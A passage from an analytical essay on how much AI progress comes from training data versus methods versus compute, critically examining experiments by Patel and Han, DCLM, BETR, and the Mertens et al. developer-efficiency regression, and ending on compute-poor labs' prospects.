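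Millidge's main example is a comparison of Llama 2 (2023) with Qwen3 (2025). The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which was larger and contained a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Microsoft's small Phi models, which trained partly on synthetic textbooks, also did well for their compute.

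These observations are real, but they don't isolate the effect of data. Reading more text takes more compute, so some of Qwen3's advantage over Llama 2 comes from compute. Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. That is good evidence that developers value the data, but it can't be converted into a multiplier. Millidge's claim that recent methods mattered little rests on experience in the field, and Millidge describes the argument as "theoretically just vibes". Millidge also makes an exception for 2025, citing signs that methods were starting to contribute more again, including new forms of attention and the spread of Muon.

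In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho calls this the best argument for data that Ho knows of. Ho also calculates that software progress of tenfold a year would compound to a factor of a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. That is hard to believe, because both models are transformers with fairly similar algorithms. Better data would help explain such a large gain. But Ho isn't fully convinced, because some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

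Millidge proposed testing directly whether gains come from the data or the recipe by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data, using the same compute.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose pages were picked by a trained classifier from a far larger crawl.

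Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and input length throughout. For each combination and budget, they tried several splits of compute between model size and tokens, and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. Loss is a fair measure for that step because the models being compared were trained on the same data. They then scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

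At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data had a compute multiplier of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. The headline figure, that data contributed 3.24 times as much as methods, is the ratio of these two multipliers. On a log scale, data contributed 66% of the gain and methods 34%.

The design leaves out the largest changes in methods. The period starts in 2019, after the field had moved from LSTMs to transformers. Every combination, even one with the GPT-2 recipe, also uses the best split of compute, so the comparison excludes any gain from the 2022 correction to the rule for splitting compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that those two changes made up 88% of the log gain from methods up to 2023. The two-thirds share for data therefore applies to progress among transformers that all use the best split of compute, which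 fairly describes recent years but not the whole period since 2012.

The choice of test matters here too. The Pile, a dataset that adds research papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code to web pages, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the test, OLMES, which consists of questions in ordinary English prose. The BETR results support that explanation, since selecting web pages that resembled GitHub code or arXiv papers gave lower benchmark scores than no selection. The datasets could rank very differently on a programming test.

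### A joint gain smaller than the product

If better data saves a factor of 12.0 and better methods a factor of 3.7, the two together should save a factor of 44. Patel and Han also measured the joint change, from the 2019 recipe on 2019 data to the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. It came to 1.57× a year, which compounds over six years to

$$1.57^6 \approx 15$$

That is only a third of 44. Noise doesn't explain the difference. Even at the lower ends of their error ranges, the separate yearly gains (1.45 for data and 1.19 for methods) compound to 26, while the upper end for the joint yearly gain (1.65) compounds to 20. These ranges cover one standard deviation, and Patel and Han think the true uncertainty is greater because they could tune only a few settings, but the mismatch is large.

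Yet they describe the two effects as mostly independent. Their evidence comes from a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. A model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. The remaining 12% includes noise as well as interactions, since they trained each combination only once.

Both findings can be true, because one is measured in test points and the other in compute. Gains that add up in points multiply in compute only if each doubling of compute is worth the same number of points. Small models are often near the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, where gaining a point takes a lot of extra compute. Suppose the first four points above the 2019 baseline are worth a factor of 4 in compute, and the next four, where the curve is steeper, are worth only a factor of 2. Two improvements of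 four points would then each have a multiplier of 4 when measured alone, but together they would be worth 8 instead of 16. Differences in the reference scores that Patel and Han used, or overlap between the gains from data and methods, could have the same effect.

The shortfall makes the shares less certain, because they depend on which improvement is counted first. If data comes first, it accounts for the full factor of 12.0, and methods add only a factor of 1.25 to reach 15. If methods come first with 3.7, data adds a factor of 4.0. In logarithms, data's share of the joint gain is 92% in the first order and 52% in the second. A Shapley decomposition, which averages the two, gives 72% to data, equivalent to a factor of about 7, and 28% to methods, a factor of about 2.1. Unlike the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7, these factors multiply to 15. Data has the larger share in either order, but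 a developer who already had the better methods would have gained a factor of only 4.0 from better data, not 12.0.

The joint rate of 1.57× a year is also well below the almost 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from past models. Patel and Han suggest that some improvements only show up in larger models or with longer inputs. They also held the tokenizer fixed and could test only one recipe and one dataset for each year, and these may not have been the best available.

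### How much older datasets differ

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a larger experiment on data, appears to find a smaller effect. It fixes the training recipe, the compute budget and a set of 53 downstream tasks, so researchers vary only the data. The raw data is 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, training models with 400 million to 7 billion parameters.

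Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens performed similarly whichever of four well-known older datasets they used. Their average scores over 22 of the tasks ranged from 34.2 (C4) to 36.9 (RefinedWeb), on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. RefinedWeb, which had the highest score, contained only filtered web pages, while two of the others also included sources such as Wikipedia and books.

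Using a trained classifier to choose the pages brought a big improvement. Li and colleagues first used simple rules to remove spam and foreign-language text, then removed duplicates. They then trained a small classifier to tell ordinary web pages from helpful explanations, which were answers written for instruction-following models and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the 10% of pages that looked most like the explanations. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, raised the score to 44.1 with the same compute. In an earlier comparison at the same scale, the classifier did 3.5 to 6.3 points better with these explanations than with more conventional examples such as Wikipedia articles. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good pages.

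Gundlach and colleagues infer from these results that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency. The scores support this. When Li and colleagues doubled the training tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, its score rose by 4.8 points on DCLM-Baseline and by 3.2 on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. At those rates, the 2.7-point difference between C4 and RefinedWeb corresponds to a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in compute, and the 7.2-point difference between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline to a factor of 2.8 to 4.8. This conversion is rough because the gain from a doubling changes with the score, but even the high end of the second range is well below the tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

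The BETR experiments produced a similar result with a better method, using more than 500 models and budgets up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP. BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over a pool cleaned like RefinedWeb and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline, which implies a multiplier of about 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline over the pool.

| Change of data | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| C4 to RefinedWeb, converted from the scores of Li and colleagues | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.5 to 1.8 |
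| RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline, converted in the same way | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.8 to 4.8 |
| RefinedWeb-style pool to DCLM-Baseline, implied by the BETR results | $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ | about 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb-style pool to BETR's selection | $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ | 4.7 |
| OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, in Patel and Han's experiment | $10^{19}$ | 12.0 |

The last row conflicts less with the others than it appears to. It covers six years of work on datasets, including the introduction of classifiers like the one behind DCLM-Baseline, while the first row covers only datasets from before those classifiers. A factor of up to 2 among the older datasets, 3 to 5 from the classifier, and a little more from later refinements would multiply to roughly 12. Patel and Han's figure is still the least reliable in the table, because it comes from the smallest models and because OLMES resembles the kind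 of text that is more common in the newer datasets.

### What loss leaves out

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Better data is one possible explanation for the factor of 6.5 between Gundlach and colleagues' total gain and Ho and colleagues' larger estimate. Data may have contributed more than that since 2012, because both totals are based on loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting the next word. Ho and colleagues measured progress on text that included WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which consists mostly of newspaper articles. A developer who replaces ordinary web pages with worked mathematics problems and clear explanations may get a model that is much better at answering questions but hardly any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper story.

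*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites research by Saada and colleagues in which filtering training data with a quality classifier improved benchmark scores but not the loss on high-quality text. Similarly, Steven Byrnes thinks the gains from better data probably show up in benchmarks and in use, but not in perplexity (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

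So two estimates can both be right even if data is a small factor in one and the larger part of software progress in the other. Benchmarks are more relevant to the question of what models can do, but they overstate the contribution of data, because dataset builders keep the versions that score well on them. Li and colleagues chose their classifier by its benchmark results, and the BETR team argues that most data selection has implicitly targeted benchmarks in this way. The selection that came first on ten benchmarks but third on 39 others shows how much of a measured gain can disappear on other tasks. But when the team chose pages to match the 39 and tested on the ten, the model still did as well as or better than models trained on data from existing filters, so part of the gain from better data carries over.

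### Filtering with more compute

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant, mainly because better methods made very large training runs possible, a benefit that their small runs can't measure. They also suspect that data selection matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in the training data takes up room it needs for useful material, while a large model may have room for both.

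The best evidence for this comes from Mohri and colleagues. Training on all of Common Crawl is far too expensive, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept half of the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2%. They then trained increasingly large models on each version for longer and longer, repeating the text as needed, and looked for the lowest loss achievable with each version on three collections of cleaner text.

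The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never performed as well when trained on the unfiltered text as it did on most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually performed better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. Adding documents made of random strings barely affected the larger models, and adding real documents with their words in scrambled order improved them, presumably because the models could still learn which words occur together.

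Filtering leaves less text to train on. The filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 training tokens per parameter was the right amount. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so its developer would have to go through DCLM-Baseline more than five times. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of repetition started to fade after about four passes. Many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

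However, filtering would stop helping only at far more compute than frontier models use today. Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossover point moved as they enlarged the sample to 10 billion tokens, then extrapolated to the full 240 trillion. They estimate that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP they cite as the best estimate of frontier pretraining compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in almost five years. That date is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers a factor of 24,000 in the amount of text, applies only to dense transformers, and ignores post-training. Until then, Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is limited.

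The best filter becomes less strict well before the crossover. In the BETR experiments, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at $10^{20}$ FLOP, while the fitted trend favoured keeping the top 30% at $10^{23}$ FLOP. This is consistent with *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), which concludes that filters help mainly by removing bad data at scale, because a tiny set of excellent pages lacks the variety that pretraining needs.

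Researchers disagree about whether small experiments can identify the best dataset. Li and colleagues found that they can. Across ten ways of curating data, results for models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion, and results at 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98. Ardalani and colleagues report that the scaling curves of different datasets often cross, so that the better dataset at small scale is worse at large scale. But many of these crossings lie far beyond their largest models, and their fits call for caution because the reported gains are inconsistent. They report that removing exact duplicates made training 100 times as efficient and that also removing near-duplicates gained a further factor of 10, which implies a combined gain of 1,000, but they give it as 300. The rankings of Li and colleagues are a safer guide within the range they tested,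 roughly up to $10^{22}$ FLOP.

Larger training runs also benefit more from having a bigger dataset. OpenWebText has enough text for a model trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP, but at 20 tokens per parameter, a run would use up its 9 billion tokens at about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and go through them four times at about $4 \times 10^{20}$. Beyond that point, a 2025 dataset would help mainly by being bigger. Patel and Han's 12.0× includes almost none of this benefit. The multiplier for choosing better pages probably shrinks as compute grows, while the multiplier for having more pages rises. Nobody has measured their combined effect in a model of frontier size.

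### Synthetic data

Nearly all the data in these tests was selected from the same web crawl. Developers also pay experts to write new material, and they use models to generate or rewrite text. Patel and Han tested neither kind of data. Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case for data, because they can cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a large factor.

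In one of the more systematic tests of rewriting, Ardalani and colleagues had a language model rewrite web documents as clearer prose, questions with answers, and textbook chapters. They trained models on the rewritten text alone, the original text alone, and mixtures with one third or two thirds rewritten. Mixtures consistently gave a lower loss than either kind of text alone, but the best proportion changed with the amount of compute. The synthetic datasets also ranked much more consistently across kinds of test text than the filtered datasets did.

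The BETR experiments allow a rough benchmark comparison of web text with and without rewriting, because the team used two pools. One of them, Nemotron-CC, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC scored 60.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.6% for the pool without rewritten text. When the team filtered both pools with the DCLM classifier, the scores were 67.3% and 63.1%, so rewriting seems to add something that filtering doesn't. But some of the advantage may have other causes, because Nemotron-CC also has fewer duplicates, and the team removed test questions only from the other pool, since their method can't detect rephrased ones.

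Rewriting text also takes compute, which counts of training compute usually leave out. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs at least $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens, half of the $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP used to train each model in the comparison. This extra compute matters little if many models use the same text. But a developer who generates a new dataset for every model is partly replacing training compute with compute for generating data, and an analyst who ignores this will overstate data progress.

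### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Gains from reinforcement learning are harder to attribute to data or methods. Developers give a model tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or errands on a copy of a shopping website, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The tasks are data, and the rule for adjusting the parameters is a method. Patel and Han stress that much of the progress of the past two years came from this stage, which their experiment leaves out. The estimate that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute doesn't divide the gain between tasks and methods either.

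A direct test would hold the starting model, the learning rule and the compute fixed, and replace an old set of tasks with a new one. None of the experiments described here does that. The result would also depend on the starting model, which learns nothing from tasks it always fails, because there is no success to reinforce, or from tasks it already always solves. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work well partly because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some of the problems by chance, and credits much of that improvement to their data. The same set of tasks could therefore have a multiplier near 1 with a 2022 model and a large one with a 2025 model.

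## Measuring how much a developer's own technique matters

The experiments so far used public recipes and datasets. Leading developers keep most of theirs secret, so no outsider can retrain one company's model with another company's data. Outsiders can still compare released models and check whether some developers consistently get higher scores from the same training compute. Mertens and colleagues did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

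They divide software progress into shared progress, which raises every developer's scores over time, and a lasting advantage specific to one developer, which they call "secret sauce". The advantage can come from fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, stronger models used as teachers, or engineering skill. We therefore can't tell from a large advantage whether a developer has better methods or better data.

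### The regression

The full equation adds a term for the developer and a leftover for each model to the version given earlier:

$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score on MMLU-Pro after the adjustment for guessing, and $C_i$ is its training compute, calculated as $6ND$. The term $\delta_t$ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, $\nu_j$ depends on its developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. Ten major developers each have their own $\nu_j$. The other developers form three groups by the typical compute of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline.

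The developer terms reduce the selection bias that Whitfill described, in which the effect of good engineering appears as an effect of scale. They don't remove it entirely, because $\nu_j$ stays fixed while a company's engineers may improve, and because 687 of the 809 models belong to the three catch-all groups.

The formula that gave 7.5× for shared progress also converts the developer terms into compute multipliers. With the slope $\beta_c$ at 0.789, Microsoft's multiplier is $10^{1.407/0.789}$, or about 60, so a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score in the same period.

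| Developer | Coefficient (standard error) | Compute multiplier over small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

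The regression is least informative about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose estimates are too uncertain to distinguish them from small developers. OpenAI's multiplier ranges from 1.4 to 79 within one standard error of the estimate. The three companies' models are so much larger than the baseline group's that a small change in the regression's slope greatly changes their expected scores.

Models from the same developer also differ a lot. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of $\varepsilon_i$ used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. If the less efficient model scored 50%, the other would score about 78% with the same compute. On hard mathematics problems, the efficiency gap was 186-fold. Some of this variation must come from specialised training, but $\varepsilon_i$ also includes errors in the compute figures.

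### Fine-tuned copies

Most of the data comes from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which let anyone submit a model. Many of the 770 leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same models, and together they draw on only 211 base models. The full sample of 809 models therefore provides much less independent evidence than 809 separate training runs would.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell who deserves credit for a model's score. Mertens and colleagues assign only 122 entries to the major developers, so most fine-tuned versions must count towards other groups. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a Qwen model, Alibaba did nearly all the training, but the good score raises the average for the hobbyist's group. That probably makes the major developers' lead look smaller than it is.

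The dates are a problem too. Shared progress of 7.5× over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods is about 3.5× a year, which fits most estimates from release records. But the coefficient for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, slightly higher than the 0.692 for the last period, which would mean that shared progress stopped in mid-2024. More likely, people kept uploading new versions of old models. A version of Llama 2 uploaded in late 2024 would count as a late model, although Meta trained the original in 2023.

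### Advancing the frontier and reaching a fixed score

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, rounding the shares of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. They find that technique matters far more below the frontier. At 15% on MMLU-Pro, a modest score, the 50-fold saving among major developers grows to about 8,000-fold when they include small developers.

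The 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained even after accounting for period and developer. Among the major developers' models, compute explains 45%.

The two conclusions differ partly because of arithmetic. The recorded compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, which would outweigh a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress even if that gain were equally useful to every developer. When we follow the smallest model that reaches a fixed score, compute falls because of how we chose the models, so software has to account for the whole improvement. The same multiplier could produce both results. Together they show that developers used better software to build both stronger models and ones that need less compute, but they don't show that software works better in small models.

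### GPT-4.5's training compute

The frontier result depends heavily on a third-party estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, $10^{27.6}$ or about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size at launch (Fortune, 2025), so Mertens and colleagues took the estimate from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson.

Thompson (2026) describes these estimates as best guesses. An entry of two trillion parameters means roughly one to three trillion. The estimates can be accurate, as when Thompson put Grok 3 at three trillion parameters months before xAI confirmed that number. But training compute also depends on the number of tokens, which Thompson first estimates by multiplying the parameter count by a typical ratio. Unless the token estimate is later corrected, a parameter count that is double the true value makes the compute estimate four times too high. Thompson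 also infers model size partly from jumps in benchmark scores, including those on MMLU-Pro, so using the resulting compute estimates to explain MMLU-Pro scores is partly circular.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the figure in the regression, but this estimate is also weak because it too appears to come from benchmark scores. A better check is to calculate the total from the hardware used. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, training took between $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The figure in the regression is 7 to 32 times as high.

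An error this large also changes what we conclude about OpenAI's technique. If GPT-4.5 used $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, it was about a quarter as compute-efficient as the regression predicts for an OpenAI model. If it used $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, it was about 15 times as efficient as the same coefficients predict.

### A shallower slope among large models

The slope, which is how much the log-odds rise with ten times as much compute, is also doubtful. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute and found a slope of 1.10 among the smaller models but only 0.47 among the larger ones. The pooled slope of 0.79 may therefore exaggerate the effect of extra compute on the larger models. With a slope of 0.47, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. With the pooled slope, it accounts for 2.9, which is more than the whole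 gain.

Changing the slope and GPT-4.5's compute together gives a wide range for compute's contribution to that gain of 2.5:

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | With the pooled slope (0.79) | With the large-model slope (0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| $4 \times 10^{27}$, used in the regression | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| $5.6 \times 10^{26}$, upper hardware estimate | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, lower hardware estimate | 1.7 | 1.0 |
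| $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, Epoch AI's list | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column probably corrects too much in the lower rows. If the compute figures for proprietary models are too high, those models sit too far to the right on the graph, which makes the slope among large models look shallow. Correcting GPT-4.5's compute but keeping the shallow slope would then count the same error twice. With the hardware estimates, compute contributed between 40% and 90% of the gain, and the upper half of that range seems more likely. Compute was probably the largest contributor, but these data can't support a range as narrow as 80–90%.

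Splitting the sample also changes the estimates of technique. Shared progress is 1.7× among the major developers' smaller models and 51× among their larger ones, mainly because of the shallower slope. Microsoft's 26-fold lead over DeepSeek shrinks to 1.3-fold among large models, while xAI's lead over Meta grows from about 3-fold to 52-fold. Nvidia has the highest multiplier in the full sample but the lowest among large models, where it trails Meta by a factor of about 22,000. That gap is not believable and probably reflects a few unusual entries. The multipliers therefore describe the particular models each developer released and should not be treated as a stable measure of skill.

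Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope became steeper over time, as it might if new methods worked best at large scale. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than its standard error of 0.19. The test is too weak to show whether the multipliers are the same at every scale or depend on it.

### The check without outside estimates

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without proprietary models to show that their conclusion did not depend on guesses about them. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model in the last period. Compute contributed +1.5, shared progress +0.7, the developer −0.3 and the individual model −0.7. These add up to 1.2, but the paper gives the total as 2.5, and the two models' scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply a gain of 1.8.

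The regression also uses a compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 that is about 18 times too high. Its figure is $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, which is what the rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives for all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and only 37 billion parameters are active for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The rule should use the active parameters, which gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for 14.8 trillion training tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) arrives at a similar $2.9 \times 10^{24}$, and the chip hours this implies are close to the number DeepSeek reported.

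With the corrected figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5 of the 1.8 gained between Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, or just over a quarter, and software contributes the rest. The check therefore doesn't support the claim that compute dominates, and for this pair of models it suggests that software mattered more. The error also helps explain why DeepSeek, a company known for efficient training, has the lowest multiplier of the ten. Its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, had 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, so the same mistake would make that model look inefficient too.

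### How a small model got so cheap

The 50-fold saving at the 15% threshold comes from comparing Flan-UL2, a Google model that took $10^{23.1}$ FLOP to train, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which took $10^{21.4}$. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron. Nvidia started with a finished 15-billion-parameter model, measured how strongly each part of the network responded to sample text, and removed the least important parts. It then trained what was left to imitate the original model's predictions, using only 94 billion tokens.

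The figure of $10^{21.4}$ FLOP covers only that last step. The original model was trained on eight trillion tokens, which took about $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly 300 times as much. With that training included, the total is about six times Flan-UL2's compute rather than one-fiftieth of it.

Only part of the compute used to train the original model should be attributed to Minitron, since Nvidia also used the original and derived an 8-billion-parameter model from it. But even if none of that compute were counted, running the original over the 94 billion tokens to produce predictions for Minitron to imitate would have taken about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, more than training Minitron itself. Including this step cuts the compute saving from about 50-fold to 24-fold. For the whole family of three models, Muralidharan and colleagues report that their approach used 1.8 times less compute than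 training each one from scratch.

Nvidia's multiplier of 61 therefore partly measures its access to a larger model. Microsoft's multiplier of 60 has a similar explanation. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that earlier models in Microsoft's Phi series largely distilled the capabilities of GPT-4. The later phi-4 outperformed GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions with minimal changes to its architecture, and the paper credits better data, the order of training and new post-training methods. Much of Microsoft's advantage therefore counts as data progress and distillation, and little of it as architecture.

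The 8,000-fold saving is harder to assess because Mertens and colleagues do not name the model behind it. If the starting point was again Flan-UL2, the final model took only about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That is close to the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment, which was so small that they tested their models on fairly easy questions. A model trained from scratch on that budget would be very unlikely to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro. Either the final model inherited knowledge from a larger model or someone recorded its training tokens incorrectly.

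A developer who can use a strong model that someone else has paid for still gets these savings. But like Scher's catch-up rate, they are a poor guide to the cost of reaching a capability for the first time.

### Reasoning models and 2026

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they put the ten back, compute contributed less to progress at the frontier but still more than any other factor.

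Their sample ends just as the leading developers moved to models that reason step by step before answering. In a February 2025 roadmap, which Thompson (2024) quotes in a running log of news about the model, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its "last non-chain-of-thought model". GPT-4.5 had the top score on MMLU-Pro, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A decomposition based on coding could therefore have a different frontier model and attribute a different share to compute.

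Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training used so little compute that developers could increase it several times over without adding much to the total, and new reasoning techniques made the increase worthwhile. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute, so compute's contribution to the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would be negative.

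This was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. At the pooled slope, three times as much compute adds only about 0.4 to the log-odds. The models that used the most compute were often not the best, so the growth of the largest runs overstates compute's contribution to the best models in that period.

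Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary, because post-training would soon take up too much of the budget to keep growing faster than the rest. GPT-6 Astra is estimated at $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, above even the upper hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI has since gone back to larger runs. Compute's share of progress could therefore be higher in 2026 than between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Estimating that share with this regression would require each model's post-training compute and the compute it uses per answer, and developers rarely publish either.

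## Judging whether a compute-poor team can keep up

Nvidia and Microsoft made their small models efficient partly by using larger models to help train them. A team with little compute can use stronger models in the same way, and can also invent or copy better methods. Whether that is enough depends on what the team lacks and what it is trying to achieve.

### Staff, compute and data

A "small team" may be short of staff, compute or data. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In July 2026 it released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a few hundred people are evidently enough to train a very large model. A shortage of compute is more serious. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI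 (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Data is scarcest for independent companies, which have nothing like the video that ByteDance collects from its users.

A team with a tenth of the leader's compute might try to lead the frontier, follow it by some months, or win on a narrow task. To lead, its software would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader's. Following is much easier, because the team only needs the effective compute that the leader had some time ago. If both use equally good software and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, a compute gap of $G$ puts the follower behind by

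$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

With compute growing fivefold a year and software improving threefold to tenfold, $g$ is between 15 and 50. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is therefore 7 to 10 months behind, and one with a third is 3 to 5 months behind.

Ho considers three ways for compute-poor developers to make up for having less compute: developing better methods and data faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones, since equal gains would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

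### Inventing better methods

Developers who are short of compute have a reason to try risky methods that might save it. DeepSeek, for example, invented a form of attention that needs less memory, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. A laboratory planning an enormous run may prefer a recipe it trusts, because a failure would be so expensive.

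Ho still expects labs with more compute to invent faster. They can run more and larger experiments, and improvements that depend on scale are worth more to them. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

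Moonshot's own figures allow a rough check. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report for its successor, says the new model uses 104 billion per token and that changes to architecture, training and data improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5×. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that one of those changes, a new way of passing information between layers, matched the standard design with 20% less training compute.

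The two models came out a year apart, so Moonshot's improvement is close to the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field up to 2023. Moonshot's figure probably leaves out gains from post-training, but it isn't evidence that the company is improving several times faster than its rivals. Moonshot also used more compute for K3 than for K2. If K3 was trained on at least as many tokens, it took at least 3.25 times as much compute, which accounts for at least 56% of the growth in effective compute. So better software probably contributed less to the improvement than extra compute did, even at a compute-poor developer known for its methods.

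### Muon's path from a speed contest

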